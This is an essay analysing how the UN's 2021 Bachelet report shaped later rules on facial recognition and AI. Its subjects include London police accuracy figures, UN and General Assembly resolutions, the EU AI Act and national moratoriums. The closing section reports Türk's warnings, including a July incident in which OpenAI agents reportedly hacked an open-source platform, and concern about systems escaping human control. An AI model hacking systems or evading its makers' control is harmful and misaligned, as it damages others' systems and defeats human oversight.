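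The law is late, as the Met first tried live facial recognition in 2016 and has used it operationally since 2020. After consulting from December 2025 to February 2026, the government announced in November, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), that it would legislate. The planned watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. On 17 November the Police Reform Bill had still not reached Parliament, and William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, listed questions the plans left open. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), these include how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a given application was acceptable, and whether the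 watchdog would have enough money. Webster supports the plans, but the gaps he listed are much the same ones Bachelet wanted governments to close before using the technology.

Meanwhile, police use of live facial recognition has grown. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives a figure of 203 Met deployments in the year to September 2025. The Met carried out 295 in the first nine and a half months of 2026. The government has put £11 million into tripling the number of vans available to forces in England and Wales. The human rights group Liberty welcomed the promised law but said the safeguards should have come before the cameras. Legislating without a pause has let police make well over a thousand arrests that a moratorium would have delayed or prevented. It has also removed much of the pressure to finish the law, since the police already have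 what they want from the legislation.

### Seventeen false alerts or four and a half million scans

The Met tends to express its errors as a share of all the faces it scans. Ten false alerts in more than three million faces came to 0.0003%, which seems negligible. Critics can instead divide the same errors by the number of alerts, which gives a larger figure.

| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts | Arrests |
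|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | about 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% | 962 |
| Met, 6 January to 16 October 2026 | about 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | about 1 in 273,000 | 0.6% | 1,496 |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | about 1 in 330,000 | 100% | 0 |

The arrests in the first row come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The second row adds up the entries in the 2026 log, where face counts are estimates and a few lines are slightly inconsistent. The third row is a mid-trial count from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

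Per face, the railway cameras did slightly better than the Met's. Yet their only alert was wrong. The reason is that the false share of alerts depends on how many wanted people walk past as well as on the software:

false share = (f × N) ÷ (f × N + r × W)

Here N is the number of passers-by who aren't on the watchlist, f is the chance that the system wrongly matches any one of them, W is the number of listed people who pass, and r is the chance that the system recognises any one of those. As W approaches zero, the share of matches that are false approaches 100%, however small f is.

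At the Met's 2026 rate, the station with 50,000 passengers a day, two of them on the list, would get a false alert about every five and a half days. If the system recognised both listed people every day, there would be 11 true alerts in the same time, so about 8% of alerts would be false, compared with 0.6% for the Met. The software is equally good in both places, but the Met had far more matches to find, about one for every 1,600 faces compared with one for every 25,000 at the station.

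Both denominators are legitimate. A passer-by who wants to know the risk of being stopped by mistake should divide false alerts by faces, while an officer deciding how far to trust an alert should divide them by all alerts. By the officer's measure, the Met's alerts are highly reliable. Even if all of the about 50 alerts in the 2026 log that the Met counts as true but unconfirmed were wrong, the false share would be only a little over 2%. None of these figures shows how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. Measuring that requires a controlled test like NPL's, with known people in the crowd.

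A correct alert can also flag someone who has done nothing new. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 stops count as successes in the accuracy figures, so the false-alert rate leaves them out, though many people will think the intrusion reasonable for checking on sex offenders. In *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners*, Big Brother Watch objected that most of the people flagged in the Met's 2024–25 figures were not wanted for arrest. In 2026 a little over half of the alerts led to an arrest.

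Supporters of a ban think these calculations measure the wrong thing. If the harm lies in checking innocent people's identity without suspicion, the relevant number is about 4.65 million scans, over 99.9% of which produced no alert, and a perfect algorithm would not change that number. Defenders can reply that a scan does a passer-by very little harm if it finds nothing and the system then deletes it. In Croydon, the Met deleted the images of people who matched nobody.

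More evidence could settle much of this dispute. Researchers could count passers-by by ethnicity, compare crime in Croydon with crime in similar places without cameras, and measure whether people avoid demonstrations where police scan faces. Good results on all three would greatly weaken the case for a pause on grounds of error or bias. They would not address the objection of the EDPB and EDPS, who hold that a State may not trade away anonymity in public for any benefit. Someone who accepts such a trade in principle still has to decide whether an arrest justifies the number of scans it takes, which was about 3,100 in London in 2026.

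## What governments and UN bodies did afterwards

Several governments and courts have restricted facial recognition since September 2021, but some had started before Bachelet published her report, and timing alone is weak evidence of her influence. A text that cites the report is stronger evidence than one that only shares its distinctive wording, but both are better evidence than timing.

### The Human Rights Council takes note

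The UN Human Rights Council, which had requested the report, adopted resolution 48/4, *Right to privacy in the digital age*, on 7 October 2021, about three weeks after the report's release. In the resolution, the Council noted OHCHR's reports on privacy "with interest" and cited Bachelet's in a footnote. Noting a report "with interest" is a diplomatic courtesy and does not commit anyone to its recommendations.

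The Human Rights Council's resolution contains no moratorium. It calls on States to ensure that facial recognition and similar technologies "do not enable arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", including of peaceful protesters. This adds little to article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which already forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, and police who believe their use of facial recognition is lawful can continue it. The Council also asked States to regulate the sale, transfer, use and export of surveillance technology.

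The Council did take up Bachelet's recommendation on due diligence. She had recommended that States and companies "systematically" conduct it at every stage of an AI system's life, whether they build the system, trade in it or run it. Paragraph 10 of the resolution encourages this in nearly the same words, but omits "systematically". In December 2022 the UN General Assembly, in which every member State has a vote, noted OHCHR's reports with interest and again cited hers in a footnote. Its resolution 77/211 restored "systematically" and added her call for regular impact assessments, but it doesn't call for a moratorium either. Due diligence was presumably easier to agree on because governments can endorse it without having to switch off any systems.

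The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of groups working on digital rights, welcomed resolution 48/4 but thought it essential that the Council go further. APC wanted the Council's members to back a worldwide moratorium on trading or using privately made surveillance tools, and to demand a ban on any technology that cannot comply with human rights law. Bachelet had called for the same ban, but the moratorium is closer to the one David Kaye proposed in 2019. In a separate discussion of Bachelet's report, APC welcomed her calls for moratoriums on high-risk AI and on biometric recognition in public spaces.

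The UN Human Rights Council had also asked for another privacy report, A/HRC/51/17, which it received in 2022. In it, OHCHR warned that identifying people afterwards from recorded images can be as intrusive as live recognition if authorities don't use it "with utmost restraint". That supports reading the 2021 moratorium as covering searches of stored footage. OHCHR also pointed to Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition tool by collecting billions of photographs from the internet. Thousands of law enforcement agencies had used the tool.

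OHCHR repeated the call for a moratorium on hacking tools until adequate safeguards exist, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. OHCHR also saw an immediate need to restrict biometric recognition in public spaces and wanted States to limit public surveillance to specific places and times, according to International Diplomat's *Spyware and surveillance*.

In October 2023 the UN Human Rights Council came closer to Bachelet's reasoning. Its resolution 54/21, *Right to privacy in the digital age*, acknowledges that some applications "may not be compatible with international human rights law" and stresses that remote biometric surveillance raises serious concerns about proportionality because it is highly intrusive and affects large numbers of people. Under Bachelet's legal test, a disproportionate measure must stop. The Council didn't draw that conclusion and instead repeated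 its 2021 request that the technology not enable unlawful surveillance. This time it welcomed OHCHR's work in general terms, without naming her report.

### "Refrain from or cease"

The strongest sign of Bachelet's influence at the UN is in General Assembly resolution 78/213, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies*, although it doesn't cite her report. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 19 December 2023. Czechia submitted it with Mexico, South Africa, the Maldives and the Netherlands, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In March 2024, the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, also without a vote. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other States backed the resolution, UN News (2024) reported.

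Both resolutions have a clause that resembles paragraph 59(c) of Bachelet's report:

| | Bachelet, paragraph 59(c) | Resolution 78/213, paragraph 20(b) | Resolution 78/265, paragraph 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | States | Member States and, where applicable, other stakeholders | The same |
| What they should do | Ban some applications, impose moratoriums on others | "refrain from or cease" | "refrain from or cease" |
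| Activity | Sale and use, under the moratorium | Use | Use |
| Systems that break the law | Those that "cannot be operated in compliance" with human rights law | Those "impossible to operate in compliance" with it | The same |
| Risky systems | Those that "carry a high risk" | Those that "pose undue risks" | The same, especially for people in vulnerable situations |
| End point | For the moratorium only, "unless and until adequate safeguards" are in place | "unless and until the adequate safeguards" are in place | None |

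All three texts list the two categories in the same order, and the 2023 resolution ends with almost the same condition as Bachelet's. Coincidence seems unlikely, though the drafters could have taken the language from an intermediate document.

The General Assembly's wording differs substantially from Bachelet's. A government that bans or suspends a technology stops everyone under its jurisdiction from using it, whereas one that "refrains" only has to stop using it itself. The Assembly also asked other stakeholders, including companies, to refrain, but it did not ask anyone to make companies comply. It left out sales, so a vendor remains free to export a system that its own government has stopped using.

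"Undue" also allows more than "high" does. London's police might accept that scanning millions of faces carries a high risk for privacy and still argue that the arrests justify it, so the risk is not undue and the clause doesn't apply. Under Bachelet's wording, they would have to stop until the safeguards were in place, however good their reasons.

The 2023 resolution also combines Bachelet's separate calls for a ban and a moratorium. Read literally, it would let a State resume using an application once adequate safeguards are in place, even if the application is impossible to operate lawfully and no safeguard could be adequate. Several news outlets had made much the same mistake in 2021. The 2024 text avoids this problem by not specifying when use may resume. This makes little difference for systems that are only risky, even though it makes the text look stricter, because a State could always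 say that new safeguards had made the risk acceptable.

The 2024 resolution covers only non-military AI, and the 2023 one does not mention facial recognition. Neither is binding. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, still strongly commended the 2024 clause, and campaigners can at least quote it to any government that allowed it to pass.

Consensus on such texts has since weakened. In the Assembly's 2025 session, its human rights committee voted on 41 of its 56 proposals, according to UN Press's *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, regretted that States had called votes on almost all the resolutions that used to pass by consensus. The United States, which had led the 2024 text, said it now negotiated only where it saw a chance to advance its priorities.

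### European measures that began earlier

The firmest legal limits came from Europe, and Bachelet had little influence on most of them. The European Commission proposed restricting live facial recognition in April 2021, five months before her report. OHCHR cites the relevant article of that proposal as one of the "recent efforts to limit or ban" the technology. The office also drew on European work for its recommendation against social scoring, citing the EU's submission and a 2020 paper written for a Council of Europe committee, along with a draft UNESCO recommendation.

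Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. It forbids police to use live biometric identification in public spaces except to find missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours.

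An exception is available only if a member State has passed a law allowing it. By default, use is therefore paused until a parliament legislates, which is fairly close to what Bachelet wanted. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, so a standing watchlist of 18,000 names like London's would be hard to defend.

In other respects the Act is narrower than her request. It classifies searches of recorded footage as high-risk but doesn't ban them. It bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, while she objected to its use by police, which the Act permits under the rules for high-risk systems. However, its ban on social scoring goes beyond her example because it covers companies as well as governments.

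The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images. Data protection law still applies in the meantime, but companies can sell high-risk systems before the Act's main safeguards take effect, which Bachelet wanted to prevent.

The European Parliament came closer to Bachelet's position on 6 October 2021, one day before the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 48/4. It voted 377 to 248 to call for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition to identify people other than victims of crime. The moratorium would last until the systems met conditions that included freedom from bias, strict oversight and evidence of necessity. This resembles paragraph 59(d) of Bachelet's report, but the requirement for evidence of necessity makes it more demanding.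 However, the Parliament's resolution was not binding, and a parliamentary committee had finished the draft in July, before her report appeared.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, also mentions a moratorium. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible, so one that finds none has arguably complied. The convention binds only States that ratify it, and they need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

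In December 2021, Italy adopted a moratorium on the installation and use of video surveillance with facial recognition in public places, covering both private parties and public authorities. The deputy Filippo Sensi had presented a bill for such a pause that April, before Bachelet's report. The law exempts authorities that prevent or prosecute crime if the data protection regulator approves, and courts and prosecutors don't need that approval. It therefore mainly restricts businesses and local governments, although Bachelet was most worried about the police.

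Parliament's moratorium also differs from Bachelet's proposal in how it ends. It was to expire on 31 December 2023, or earlier if Parliament passed a law regulating the technology, and Parliament later extended it by two years. A deadline puts pressure on legislators, but if they miss it, the pause lapses with no safeguards in place. Bachelet's version would keep the cameras off until safeguards existed.

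In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights considered a use of AI that OHCHR had wanted to rule out altogether. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted protester. Police found pictures of this online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later, apparently with the help of live facial recognition. In July 2023 the court found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. It held that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester could not be necessary in a democratic society. The judgment is based on the European Convention on Human Rights and leaves open whether police may use live recognition against serious crime. Russia had by then left the Council of Europe, so the ruling was unlikely to change practice in Moscow.

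### More cameras all the same

Governments outside Britain have given police new powers to use facial recognition. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and let police use the technology to identify people who attended anyway. OHCHR had asked States in 2020 never to identify peaceful demonstrators in this way, and the Council had twice warned against unlawful surveillance of assemblies. The AI Act's ban on live identification, which had taken effect in Hungary the month before, doesn't cover identifying marchers from recordings afterwards.

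Frankfurt is a less alarming case. Police began using live facial recognition around the main railway station in July 2025, under a state law that requires a judge's order. The AI Act's exceptions were meant to allow roughly this kind of use, and the case shows that a European pause can end through legislation.

A 2022 New Orleans ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only to look for particular suspects in violent crimes. A private non-profit's network of more than 200 cameras later began sending alerts to officers' phones when it matched a passer-by to a watchlist. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, after about two years. The city had written its safeguards before the live system started, as Bachelet recommended, but the police worked around them by letting the non-profit run the cameras. Bachelet's proposed moratorium covered sale as well as use, so it would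 also have applied to the supplier if it had been enforced.

### Türk's red lines

Volker Türk, who succeeded Bachelet in 2022, has kept AI on the office's agenda but shifted the emphasis. At a summit in India in February 2026, he warned that without urgent guardrails AI could deepen inequality and amplify bias (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*). His office's report of 18 June 2026 centred on due diligence, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. States had also been more willing to adopt due diligence than any other part of the 2021 report.

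On 7 September 2026, UN rights chief Volker Türk told the Human Rights Council that he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). He asked the countries that host AI companies, and those in their supply chains, to unite around "agreed red lines" on what the technology should never be permitted to do, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* reported that his spokeswoman pointed to a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked an open-source platform.

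The office had already used the term "red line" in its 2020 seminar note. A red line resembles Bachelet's ban more than her moratorium, because it has no end point. Bachelet gave two examples of what to ban, but press reports of Türk's speech don't mention any.

A week later he published an open letter on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. He wrote that voluntary self-regulation by the companies was "nowhere near sufficient" (quoted in Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). He welcomed a proposal by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, for more outside testing and coordination, but he also wanted governments to verify what AI systems can do, make human rights due diligence mandatory and require companies to report serious incidents.

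Much of this continues the 2021 report. Türk still judges AI mainly by its effect on human rights, still holds governments responsible for what companies do, and rejects the argument that safety protections slow innovation. He is firmer than Bachelet on due diligence by companies. She had left open whether States should require it or merely encourage it.

Türk's letter is largely about a different danger, that systems will escape their makers' control. Bachelet was worried about what officials and employers do to people with systems that work roughly as intended, such as a camera that recognises a protester. She addressed every government because any of them can buy such a camera. Türk puts a particular obligation on the few that host frontier companies, above all the United States and China, and asks them to align their rules so that competition doesn't drive standards down.

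The letter's demands, as listed by Global Issues, do not include suspending the sale or use of AI systems. A pause would arguably suit the letter's subject better than Bachelet's. Police can switch off a camera that turns out to be biased, but if an autonomous system did escape human control, later safeguards might be useless.
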